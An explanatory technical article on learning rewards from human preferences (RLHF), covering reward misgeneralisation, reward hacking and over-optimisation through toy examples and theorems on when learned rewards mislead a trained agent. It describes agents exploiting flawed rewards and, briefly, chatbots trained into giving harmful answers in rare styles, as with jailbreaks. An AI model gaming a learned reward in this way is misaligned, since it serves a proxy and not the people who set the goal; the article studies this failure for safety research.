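# When rewards learned from human preferences mislead an exploring agent

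## Learning a reward from preferences, and how it can mislead

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an AI agent for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it. People watch pairs of short recordings of the agent and pick the better one of each pair. A model turns their choices into a numerical reward, and the agent trains to collect as much of it as it can. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to two groups that introduced it independently in 2011. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled it up to neural networks that play Atari games and control simulated robots. AI companies later trained chatbots in much the same way.

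For chatbots, this approach is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), though usage varies. Kaufmann and colleagues treat RLHF as the broader term because it also covers numerical scores, corrections and written comments, while preference-based reinforcement learning covers only comparisons and rankings. The set-up for language models is simpler in one respect. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the typical case as a single step, in which the model receives a prompt and its whole answer counts as one action.

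The learned reward is an estimate from a limited set of comparisons. An agent that trains on it can come close to the behaviour people wanted, then move away from that behaviour by increasing the reward further.

### A robot in a corridor

In an invented example small enough to work out by hand, a wheeled robot stands in a corridor of eleven floor tiles, numbered 0 to 10, with a charging dock on tile 6. The robot is the agent. Its state is the tile it stands on, and its actions are to move one tile left, move one tile right or stay put. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, and a segment is a continuous piece of a trajectory.

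A reward function assigns a number to each step, and the return is the sum of those numbers along a trajectory. Many systems also discount rewards, so a reward counts for less the later it arrives, but there is no discounting in the corridor.

Suppose the owner wants the robot on the dock as soon as possible. The true reward for each step is then minus the robot's distance from the dock in tiles: −4 on tile 2, 0 on tile 6, −3 on tile 9. In practice nobody has such a formula, which is why researchers ask people to compare segments. Researchers do have one in simulations, so they can measure the true return there. They also often replace the person with a program that always prefers the segment with the higher true reward. These "synthetic" labels take little effort to produce and contain no human error.

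### The training loop

Training begins with a robot that moves more or less at random. Software then cuts segments from the recordings and puts them in pairs. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, the segments lasted one to two seconds, and people took three to five seconds on average to compare a pair. The team trained three reward models on different samples of the data and chose pairs on which the models disagreed. They called this method a crude approximation, and in some tasks it made the results worse. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found the method no better than picking pairs at random.

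The person chooses one segment, calls a tie, or says that the two cannot be compared, in which case the software discards the pair. The reward model trains on the remaining labelled comparisons, the agent trains on the rewards the model predicts, and the agent's new behaviour supplies segments for the next round.

*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical timetable for training a simulated walking figure. The figure explored for 10,000 steps before receiving any feedback. Ten rounds of feedback followed, one every 20,000 steps, each adding 100 comparisons. The last round came at step 190,000, and training continued to step 500,000.

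Learning a reward from preferences is appealing because it can work with few comparisons. Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons to nearly match ordinary training on the true reward in their simulated robot tasks. They also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which they had no reward formula, using 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

### From choices to numbers

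The step from choices to rewards rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons that resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. It assumes that people usually prefer the segment with the higher total reward, and that they do so more reliably the larger the gap. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards of segments A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))).

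Suppose the robot visits tiles 2, 3 and 4 in segment A, and tiles 2, 2 and 3 in segment B. The true rewards add up to −9 for A and −11 for B. The difference is 2, so the probability that the person prefers A is 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88.

Nobody knows the rewards in advance, so training runs the formula backwards and looks for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. It does so by minimising the cross-entropy loss, summed over all labelled comparisons:

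loss = −Σ [ μ log P(A preferred to B) + (1 − μ) log P(B preferred to A) ].

Here μ is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if the person chose B, and ½ for a tie. If the person chose A, the example contributes −log 0.88, or about 0.13. If the person had chosen B, it would have contributed 2.13, and training would have shifted the rewards to reduce that penalty. People sometimes make mistakes even when the answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming a 10% chance of a random reply, which would lower the 0.88 to 0.84.

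Suppose the robot has never gone past the dock, so that every comparison comes from tiles 0 to 6. A quite different reward function, the tile number, fits those comparisons exactly as well. On these tiles the tile number is always the true reward plus 6, and when the two segments are equally long the extra sixes cancel. Segment A now totals 9 and segment B totals 7, so the gap is still 2, the probability is still 0.88 and the loss is identical. Collecting more comparisons from the same tiles would not separate the two functions.

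They come apart on tile 7. Here is what four policies earn in ten steps from tile 0 if the reward model has settled on the tile number:

| What the robot does | Learned return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Stays on tile 0 | 0 | −60 |
| Drives to tile 3 and stops | 27 | −33 |
| Drives to the dock and stops | 45 | −15 |
| Drives on to tile 10 | 55 | −25 |

An agent that climbs the learned return improves by the true measure as well, until it reaches the dock. Then it drives past.

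### Reward misgeneralisation and its neighbours

Reward misgeneralisation occurs when a learned reward ranks behaviour correctly where it has data and wrongly elsewhere, which can happen even if every label is correct. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Casper, Davies and colleagues count it among the method's fundamental limits, because many reward functions can fit the same feedback even with unlimited data.

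In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) use "reward misidentification" to mean that a learned reward predicts unseen comparisons well but produces poor behaviour when an agent maximises it. In one of their tasks, a feeding robot learned to carry the spoon behind the patient's head. The corridor robot makes the same mistake by following a feature that correlated with success in the data.

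The error can also be more arbitrary. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that neural networks sometimes assign spuriously high rewards to states they have no data on. An agent may never encounter these "reward delusions", so its success doesn't show that the reward is sound. A new agent trained from scratch on the same reward can find them and fail.

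Several other failures look similar to an observer. The broadest label is reward hacking, which *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) applies whenever an agent does well on a stand-in reward but badly on the true one. This includes cases where a person wrote the reward by hand and got it wrong. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) give the example of a traffic designer who rewards average speed. The cars then learn to block the on-ramps to keep highway traffic moving.

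They call a reward misspecified if the best policy under it earns less true return than the best policy under the true reward. The tile-number reward is also misspecified by this definition, since its best policy earns a true return of −25, compared with −15 for the best policy under the true reward. But the two mistakes have different causes and need different remedies. The traffic designer put the wrong thing into the formula and has to notice the error and rewrite it. The corridor's owner answered every question correctly but still needs to be asked about tile 7.

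In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct but the policy learns to pursue something else. It is easy to confuse with reward misgeneralisation, if only because of the name. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on the video game CoinRun, which gives 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. The reward function was correct, since running past the coin earned nothing, but the agent had never needed to distinguish "get the coin" from "go right" in training. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

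Then there is plain failure of the training algorithm. Reinforcement learning is temperamental, and an agent may do badly because it never found the behaviour that its reward favours. Tien and colleagues check for this by taking two policies, one trained on the learned reward and one trained on the true reward, and scoring both with the learned reward. If the bad policy comes out ahead, the algorithm did its job and the reward is at fault. The robot that drives to tile 10 scores 55 against 45 for the robot that parks on the dock, so the reward is to blame. A robot that shuttled between tiles 2 and 3 would score only 23, and there the algorithm has failed. (That result would not clear the reward, which might be wrong as well.)

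The same comparison reveals goal misgeneralisation, because the CoinRun reward ranks the bad behaviour below the good. Ibarz and colleagues note two more possible causes of failure when the labels come from humans. People can mislabel a pair, or want something other than the game score that the researchers use as the true reward.

### Three ways to measure a decline

"Performance declines after early success" can describe three different graphs, and researchers do not always say which one they mean.

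The cleanest way to test the effect of more optimisation is to fix the learned reward and keep training the agent on it, as in the corridor table. Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful Atari runs, froze them and trained new agents from scratch. In three games the predicted reward rose while the actual score collapsed. Language model researchers plot similar curves and use the term "over-optimisation" for the part where further maximising the learned reward lowers the true return.

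In the full loop, the reward keeps changing, so the horizontal axis is training time and a dip is harder to interpret. It may come from a flaw in the reward that the next batch of comparisons repairs, or from the agent having to adapt to a changing reward. Ibarz and colleagues saw such temporary dips while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly updating the reward model reduces over-optimisation only with particular update choices. A single curve can also cover both a changing and a fixed reward, as in Metcalf and colleagues' schedule, where the reward changes up to step 190,000 and is fixed for the remaining 310,000 steps.

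The horizontal axis can also be the number of labelled comparisons, with a separate training run for each point. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) compares performance across different amounts of human data this way, and Ibarz and colleagues compare 6,800 labels with a half, a quarter and a sixth of that number. A fall on this graph would mean that extra labels made the agent worse, which is a much stronger claim than over-optimisation and is not implied by it.

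A low score at the end of training is weaker evidence than any of these curves, because the agent may have been getting worse from the start. To show that the true return rose and then fell, a study has to measure it throughout training.

### What exploration does

The robot reaches tile 7 through exploration, which means visiting states and trying actions it has seldom or never tried before. As training changes the policy, the situations the agent visits drift away from those in the labelled comparisons, which is known as distribution shift. How much this matters depends on coverage, which is how much of the behaviour within the agent's reach the comparisons represent. Training also pulls the agent towards situations where the reward is too high. Casper and colleagues write that a reward model is typically inaccurate outside its data, "which is precisely where the policy will learn to go".

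But exploration also supplies the data that could correct the reward. Once the robot has overshot, the owner can compare a segment on tiles 7, 8 and 9 with one in which the robot waits on the dock. The tile-number reward gives the first segment 24 and the second 18, so the predicted probability that the owner prefers the dock is about 0.0025. When the owner picks the dock, that comparison adds 6.0 to the loss, whereas the earlier one added 0.13, so the next fit has to change the reward.

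Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the comparisons at the start instead. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points without trying to win them and played endless identical volleys.

The correction depends on the agent producing something worth comparing. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two Atari games that are hard to explore, Ibarz and colleagues made no progress with preferences alone. They needed recordings of a human player to bring the agent to the interesting places. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that systematic exploration is essential when the existing comparisons may be biased or come from the wrong situations. *UBP2* (2026) steers the agent towards whatever its models are uncertain about until the feedback budget runs out, after which the agent just follows the learned reward.

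Even when people keep labelling new behaviour, their feedback can stop correcting errors in the learned reward. Casper and colleagues describe how features with overestimated rewards become more common in the feedback data while underestimated ones disappear, so errors accumulate once the policy stops generating varied behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues guard against this by pairing the agent's current behaviour with that of a reference policy, a known policy that need not be very good, so that the person always has a contrast to judge. Collecting labels too often wastes much of the information in them, but if they come too rarely, the agent will already have moved into regions where the reward is unreliable.

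## Mathematical results: what low error on labelled comparisons guarantees

An agent moves along a line that runs from −5 to +5. It starts at −5 and should stop at 0, so the true reward for stopping at position x is −|x|. This reduces the corridor to a single choice of where to stop. All the labelled comparisons come from positions at or below 0, and the learned reward is x.

Like the tile numbers in the corridor, this learned reward fits every comparison perfectly. The true reward and the learned one both put 0 two points above −2, which gives a probability of 0.881 that a person prefers it. They differ only once the agent finds positions on the right:

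| Position the agent has found | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | −5 | −5 |
| −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +2 | −2 | 2 |
| +5 | −5 | 5 |

The learned reward rises throughout, but the true reward rises from −5 to 0 and then falls back to −5, so the agent ends up no better off than if it had never moved.

### What the comparisons leave open

Suppose the reward model can represent any function of the form a·x + b·|x|. The true reward has a = 0 and b = −1, and the misleading one has a = 1 and b = 0. Where x is negative, |x| equals −x, so the function becomes (a − b)·x. Comparisons from the left half therefore determine only that a − b = 1. To the right of the target, the function is (a + b)·x, and these comparisons do not constrain a + b.

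The same thing happens with more features. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that fitting a linear reward to comparisons amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the two items' features. The data can identify only the combinations of coefficients that affect the difference in reward between the compared items.

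The data do not determine a + b, so something else must. Many fitting procedures favour small coefficients, and the smallest pair that satisfies a − b = 1 (the one with the lowest a² + b²) is a = ½, b = −½. The resulting reward equals x up to the target and 0 everywhere beyond it, so the agent neither gains nor loses learned reward by overshooting. If it stops at the first position it cannot improve on, it stops at 0. If it picks at random among the whole-number positions with the top score, it loses 2.5 points of true reward on average.

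Even this half-safe outcome depends on how an engineer writes the functions down. If the engineer replaces |x| with max(x, 0), which is 0 on the left and x on the right, the formula c·x + d·max(x, 0) covers exactly the same set of functions as before. But the data now fix c = 1, the smallest choice for d is 0, and the learned reward is x again, so the agent goes to +5. The comparisons and the preference for small coefficients are the same as before, but the model's built-in bias, which determines what happens where there are no data, has changed.

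That bias is harder to determine for neural networks. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) covers two-layer networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. It proves that outside the range of the training data, their predictions quickly become straight lines along any direction from the origin, but these lines can slope up, slope down or stay level. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) adds that the theorem does not automatically extend to the smoother units common in practice. A single GELU unit, for example, grows on one side and flattens towards zero on the other, but a network of them diverged on both sides when tested.

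Comparisons from beyond the target remove the ambiguity. Suppose people compare +2 with 0 many times. Under the true reward they choose 0 in 88.1% of cases, which corresponds to a gap of two points, so 2(a + b) = −2 and a + b = −1. Together with a − b = 1, this gives a = 0 and b = −1, the true reward. Repetition matters because a single answer shows only which position the person picked, and 12% of the time that choice is wrong. A hundred comparisons would give an estimate of a + b with a standard error of about 0.15. The agent needs less precision than that, since any negative value of a + b makes 0 the best place to stop.

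### How small the error has to be

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, worked out when a close fit rules out failures of this sort. They model the task as a Markov decision process, in which the agent's actions determine the probabilities of moving from one state to another and the agent collects a discounted reward. The data for the reward model come from a distribution D, which assigns a probability to each pair of a state and an action. Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper gives the definitions of error and regret:

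error = average over D of |learned reward − true reward| / (highest true reward − lowest true reward)

regret = (highest true return − true return of the trained policy) / (highest true return − lowest true return)

This version of regret runs from 0 to 1. The agent that stops at +5 has a regret of 1.

They call D safe for an error level ε and a regret level L if every learned reward with error at most ε leads to regret below L. The definition assumes that training finds an optimal policy for the learned reward. A single reward that meets the error condition but leads to regret of L or more makes D unsafe, even if no training procedure would produce it.

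Their first theorem shows that if D gives every state–action pair positive probability, then for any L above zero there is an ε small enough to make D safe.

A rough version of the proof is short. Let m be the smallest probability that D gives to any pair. If the average error is ε, the error on any one pair cannot exceed ε/m, in units of the reward range. With a discount factor γ, the weights on a policy's steps add up to 1/(1 − γ), so its learned return is off by at most ε/(m(1 − γ)). The learned reward can put a worse policy ahead of a better one only if the true gap between them is no more than twice that amount. Making ε small enough pushes the gap below what L allows. Fluri and colleagues improve the factor of 2 to √2 and arrive at this sufficient condition:

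ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of true returns / range of true rewards) × m × L

They also show that the bound is tight up to a factor of √2, so a cleverer proof could not relax it much.

The error must be very low when m, the share of the data that falls on the rarest pair, is small. The range of returns is never more than 1/(1 − γ) times the range of rewards, so even in the most favourable case ε has to be below m × L/√2. The corridor has 11 tiles and three actions, which makes 33 pairs. If the data cover them evenly and the owner accepts a regret of 10%, the average error must stay below about 0.2% of the reward range, which may be achievable. With a million pairs, it must stay below one part in 14 million. Even a million is small compared with the 2.5 billion two-word answers that a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows. Uneven coverage makes the requirement stricter because it lowers m.

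This theorem also does not directly cover preference-based reinforcement learning, because it requires a small error in the rewards themselves, which accurate predictions of people's choices do not establish. The negative results apply more easily. Fluri and colleagues show that when the reward error is small, many common training losses are small too, including losses on comparisons. A misleading reward that passes their error test will therefore also have a low loss on those training measures.

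### Small errors in thinly covered places

In practice nobody can reduce ε indefinitely, so Fluri and colleagues also fix ε in advance and ask which distributions are safe. A distribution D is unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least L and the state–action pairs it visits have a total probability below ε under D.

This is because a reward function can equal the maximum reward on every pair that the bad policy visits and the true reward everywhere else. Under this function, the bad policy earns the maximum reward at every step, so no other policy can beat it. The change on any pair is at most the full reward range, and the changed pairs make up less than ε of the data, so the average error stays below ε.

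In the line example, suppose the data now include a small amount from the right-hand side. Each whole-number position from 1 to 5 gets 0.1% of the data, and the six positions from −5 to 0 share the other 99.5%. Suppose also that the learned reward is correct everywhere except at +5, where it gives 0.5 instead of −5. Its average error is only 0.11% of the reward range, but the agent still stops at +5, with the maximum regret of 1.

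The usual check on a reward model, which measures how many comparisons held out from training it ranks correctly, would miss this. If both positions in a held-out pair come from the same distribution as the training data, only about 0.2% of pairs include +5, so the learned reward ranks at least 99.8% of these pairs correctly.

A reward can also fail this check badly and still be good to train on. For example, a reward function could be 6 at position 0 and |x| at every other position. Of the 50 pairs of whole-number positions with different true rewards, it correctly ranks only the ten that include 0. Its accuracy is 20%, yet the agent stops exactly where it should. This is possible because accuracy is an average over many pairs, while the agent looks for a single maximum. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) likewise reports only a weak correlation between accuracy and the regret of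 the resulting policy in experiments with language models.

Fluri's summary gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. A harmful answer can be written in many styles, such as in another language or with a cat emoji in place of every space. At least one style will be very rare in the training data, and a reward model can overrate harmful answers in that style while barely raising its average error. Training may then lead the chatbot to give harmful answers in that style.

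Collecting the data differently doesn't help if there are enough bad policies that behave differently from one another. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies, no two of which visit the same state–action pair, their shares of the data add up to at most 1, so at least one of them gets a share of ε or less. Fluri and colleagues conclude that every data distribution is then unsafe. For an error level ε of 1%, a hundred such policies are enough.

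For training without a penalty, they also found a set of linear inequalities that D satisfies if and only if it is safe. Writing them down requires knowing the true reward, the transition probabilities and the policies with high regret. Someone who knew all that would have little need to learn a reward, so the test is mainly useful for theory and toy problems.

### Adding a penalty for leaving the reference policy

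Developers usually subtract from the learned reward a penalty that grows as the agent's policy moves away from a reference policy. For a language model, the reference policy is normally the model before training on the learned reward began.

With the penalty, the positive theorem instead guarantees that the trained policy has lower regret than the reference policy, provided that D covers every state–action pair, the error is small enough, and the reference policy was not already the best choice under the true reward minus the penalty. If the reference policy was poor, the trained policy may still fall well short of a good one.

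The negative theorem still holds with the penalty, but under a stricter condition. For any fixed penalty strength and any deterministic policy with the worst possible true return, D is unsafe if it gives the pairs on that policy's route a total probability of at most ε/(1 + C), where C is a finite number that depends on the task, the policy, the penalty and L. The learned reward for the bad behaviour must be high enough to outweigh the penalty, so that behaviour must be rarer in the data for the error to stay low.

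Fluri and colleagues prove a separate version of the result for the usual RLHF recipe, which samples comparisons from the reference policy, fits a Bradley–Terry model to them and adds a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty. The penalty measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference policy's. The result holds if every prompt has at least one bad answer that the reference policy gives sufficiently rarely. They expect real language models to meet this condition, because these models put most of their probability on a tiny fraction of the possible answers.

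A small calculation shows why the KL penalty leaves room for this. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, start from the standard formula for the best policy under such a penalty:

new probability of an answer ∝ reference probability × exp(learned reward / β)

Suppose the penalty strength β is 1, one bad answer has reference probability p, and the learned reward is correctly 0 for every other answer. The trained policy gives the bad answer 90% of the time if that answer's learned reward is ln(9/p).

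For an answer that comes up once in a million samples, the overestimate needed to beat the penalty is about 16 points, which adds only about 0.000016 to the average error. For an answer that comes up once in a billion samples, the overestimate has to be about 23 points, which adds about 0.000000023. The required overestimate grows only with the logarithm of the answer's rarity, while the chance of seeing the answer in the data falls in direct proportion to its rarity. A stronger penalty multiplies the required overestimate and rules out more of the milder errors, but it does not change this pattern. This calculation does not show how well penalties work in trials.

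### From worst cases to actual learners

A real reward model might never overrate a rare answer by 16 points. Fluri and colleagues treat the learning procedure as a black box that may return the worst reward function that fits. In a summary of the work, Fluri acknowledges that deep learning often does better than its worst case. He offers the theorems as one potential explanation for jailbreaks (prompts that get a chatbot to do what it should refuse), but leaves open how many failures in practice have this cause. The theorems also cover only the policy at the end of training, so they do not establish a rise followed by a fall.

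Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, studied an actual learner, the standard Bradley–Terry fit. They constructed a task with four actions and a reward that is a weighted sum of three features. The true weights are −1, 0.1 and 0.9, so action 4 is the best:

| Action | Features | True reward | Learned reward after an unlucky label |
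|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | about 1.5 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | about 1.4 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | about 0.1 |

All but one of the comparisons are between actions 1 and 2. The other is between actions 2 and 3, and it is the only evidence about the weight of the first feature. Action 3 is one point better than action 2, but under the Bradley–Terry model the person has a 27% chance of picking action 2. If that happens, the fit gives the first feature a large positive weight, limited only by a cap on the size of the weights. The last column shows the result of that cap when the second weight is estimated correctly. The agent then takes action 1, which is one point worse than the best action.

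Averaged over the random draw of labels, the agent loses at least 0.1 however many comparisons there are, because the extra ones all go to the same pair. This example doesn't use a contrived reward function, although its data are contrived. The error comes from a single label that happens to be wrong, whereas in the line example the labels gave no information about the region beyond the target. Both agents go wrong where data are sparse, and Zhu and colleagues, like Fluri and colleagues, prove only that the end result is poor.

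The same data are enough for a more cautious learner. Zhu and colleagues consider a "pessimistic" learner, which lowers each estimated reward by an allowance for uncertainty and picks the action with the highest lowered value. Although nobody compared action 4 with anything, it differs from action 3 only in the second feature, which is also the only difference between actions 1 and 2, and people compared those two many times. The learner can therefore be confident about action 4, and its loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of comparisons n grows.

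According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a learner that trusts its estimates generally needs good coverage of every policy, since any poorly covered one might look better than it is, whereas a pessimistic learner needs good coverage of just one good policy. In the line example, comparisons between −5 and 0 would be enough for a pessimistic learner if it could measure its uncertainty about the rest of the line.

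That condition is hard to meet with a neural network. Zhu and colleagues assume a linear reward with known features, which lets them calculate the uncertainty exactly. Their error bound for nonlinear rewards contains a term that does not shrink to zero as comparisons accumulate, and they note that their algorithm may not be directly usable with a neural network.

Caution cannot replace coverage altogether. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a limit for every method that chooses an answer with the help of a reference policy and an imperfect reward model. They measure coverage by

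C = average, over the good policy's answers, of (good policy's probability / reference policy's probability)

A high C means poor coverage. If the good policy always gives one particular answer, and the reference policy gives it once in 10,000 samples, C is 10,000. For any method, there are cases with coverage no worse than C in which the regret (here simply the difference in expected true reward) is at least

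¼ × √(C × mean squared error of the reward model).

With a C of 10,000 and a typical error of 0.01, the lower limit on lost reward is 0.25, a quarter of a reward scale that runs from 0 to 1. With a C of 100, the same error gives a lower limit of only 0.025. Huang and colleagues note that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure of a reward model's quality, so their bounds could be too pessimistic for some models.

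Higuchi and colleagues instead analyse one specific learner in detail. Their reward model is a two-layer network with inputs drawn from a normal distribution, and the true reward depends on a single hidden direction in the inputs. The network learns from noisy reward scores, which are easier to learn from than comparisons. They stress that a small prediction error on the reference policy's data does not by itself guarantee a good policy, because the exponential in the policy formula magnifies mild errors where the reward is high.

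Their learner therefore gives more weight to training examples with high rewards, since the policy will favour these. Under these conditions they can bound how much true reward the trained policy loses. They find a range of suitable values for β. A lower β lets the policy pursue reward more strongly but also magnifies the learning error, and the range shrinks when the weights on the examples come from an imperfect reward model. So guarantees for particular networks are possible, at least in a setting this idealized.

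### Rewards that can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied whether there are rewards that an agent can pursue without limit and without ever lowering the true return. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if the two functions rank some two policies in opposite orders. Otherwise the pair is unhackable, and an increase in one return can never come with a decrease in the other.

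In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth one point to the owner. A reward for the attic alone is hackable because it ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. A reward of one point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on this reward but lower with the owner.

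That holds as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but not if it can also act at random. For example, one robot might clean only the attic, and only half the time, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The reward for two rooms gives the first robot 0.5 and the second 0, but the owner would give them 0.5 and 1. The two rewards rank the robots in opposite orders, so the pair of rewards is now hackable.

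Two rewards are unhackable if no change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when the agent can use any policy, including policies that choose actions at random, this holds only if the rewards rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. Their theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, in which the agent can reach every state and each reward depends only on the current step.

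The proof relies on the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. A policy's return is the sum of the rewards weighted by these frequencies, so it is linear in them. If two rewards do not rank policies identically, some small shift in the frequencies raises one return and lowers the other. The argument works for any set of policies that leaves room for small shifts in every direction. Restricting the agent to policies within some margin of the best, or to nearly deterministic ones, does not help. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem in a different way.

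The result is more favourable if the agent has only a finite list of policies to choose from. Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward then has an unhackable partner that is not constant and does not rank the policies identically. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects a small oversight in this result, which fails if the occupancy measures of all the policies lie on one straight line. Returns along a line can only rise, fall or stay level, so a second reward must rank the policies in the same order, in reverse order or all equally. The broader conclusion still holds outside this degenerate case.

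A reward model fitted to a limited set of comparisons is unlikely to rank every possible policy exactly as the true reward does. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable". They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deploying it.

This finding is much weaker than it sounds because the definition treats all disagreements alike. A learned reward that misranks two nearly equal policies is as hackable as one that sends the robot to +5. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the requirement "clearly too restrictive", and Skalse and colleagues themselves describe it as arguably too strict, adding that a hackable reward is far from certain to cause hacking. Fluri and colleagues can prove a positive theorem partly because they tolerate some regret and consider only the final policy.

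The definition also counts policies with a high true return and a low learned return, which an agent is unlikely to find by maximising the learned reward. In Skalse and colleagues' example, a robot learning to wash dishes will not solve climate change along the way. They make an exception for simple policies of this kind, because an agent might come across them early in training. People would then see good results and trust the reward, but the true return would fall as training continued. How likely this is depends on the order in which an agent finds policies, and the theorem makes no assumption about that order.

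## Mathematical results: why true performance rises and then falls

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) explain why the true return can rise at first and then fall while the agent pursues one fixed reward. They do this by tracing the path that training takes through the possible policies. The title refers to a maxim, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

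### Policies as points, rewards as arrows

Suppose a cleaning robot keeps meeting two situations, a dirty patch of floor and a person in its way. Both come up equally often whatever the robot does. It can clean the patch or ignore it, and it can push past the person or wait. Let x be the probability that it cleans and y the probability that it pushes past. Every policy is then a point (x, y) in the unit square, and the corners are the four deterministic policies.

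The owner values a cleaned patch at 2 points and a push at −1. The learned reward also gives 2 points for cleaning, but it gives +1 for pushing, perhaps because the robots that got more done in the comparisons also happened to push past people. For one encounter of each kind,

learned return = 2x + y

true return = 2x − y.

A policy's return is the dot product of its coordinates (x, y) with the reward's coordinates, which are (2, 1) for the learned reward and (2, −1) for the true one. Each reward can therefore be drawn as an arrow on the square, pointing in the direction in which its return grows fastest.

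The same picture applies to any task with finitely many states and actions. A policy's coordinates are its occupancy measure, which has one number for each state–action pair. The possible occupancy measures fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces in many dimensions, and each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. With S states and A actions, the polytope has at most S × (A − 1) dimensions. The robot has four state–action pairs but only two free choices, because it cannot change how often it meets dirt. A bonus for every meeting with dirt, whether or not the robot cleans it, would therefore raise all returns equally and would not affect its decisions.

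Karwowski and colleagues remove such irrelevant parts by projecting each reward onto the directions in which a policy can move. They then measure the angle θ between the two projected arrows. For the robot,

cos θ = (2 × 2 + 1 × (−1)) / (√5 × √5) = 0.6,

so θ is about 53°.

When the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) analyses a family of distances that includes this angle. It proves that, up to constant factors, such a distance bounds from above and below the worst loss of true return that can result from switching to a policy that scores higher under the learned reward. A large angle therefore guarantees that a damaging switch exists somewhere in the polytope, though training may never make that switch.

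### Why the path turns

Suppose the robot starts at (0.5, 0.5), where it chooses at random, and always moves in the direction that raises the learned return fastest, a procedure called steepest ascent. Nothing obstructs it in the middle of the square, so it follows the learned arrow. For each unit of distance, the true return changes by cos θ times the length of the true arrow, so it rises whenever θ is below 90°.

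At (1, 0.75) the robot already cleans every patch. It can gain more learned reward only by pushing past people more often, so the path turns and runs up the edge of the square.

| Policy | Cleans (x) | Pushes past (y) | Learned return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Where the path meets the edge | 1 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| End of training | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
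| Best for the owner | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The learned reward is equally wrong about pushing throughout. The extra pushing harms the owner from the first step, but the benefit of cleaning outweighs this harm until there is nothing more to gain from cleaning.

The true return does not always fall after reaching an edge. If the owner valued a push at +0.5, it would keep rising along the same edge. It can fall only if θ is greater than the angle between the learned arrow and the perpendicular to the edge, which is 27° here.

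A path through a larger polytope can meet many boundaries. Karwowski and colleagues prove that under steepest ascent, each stretch of the path yields at most as much learned reward per unit of distance as the previous one. The angle between the path and the direction of the learned reward increases at each turn, so they expect the risk of a decline in true performance to grow as training continues.

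The true return can also recover. Suppose the robot has three independent choices, with learned rewards of 3, 2 and 1 and true rewards of 1, −1 and 1. Under steepest ascent from the midpoint, the true return rises from 0.50 to 0.83, falls to 0.75, then rises to 1.00. Stopping at the first decline would miss the best policy on the path.

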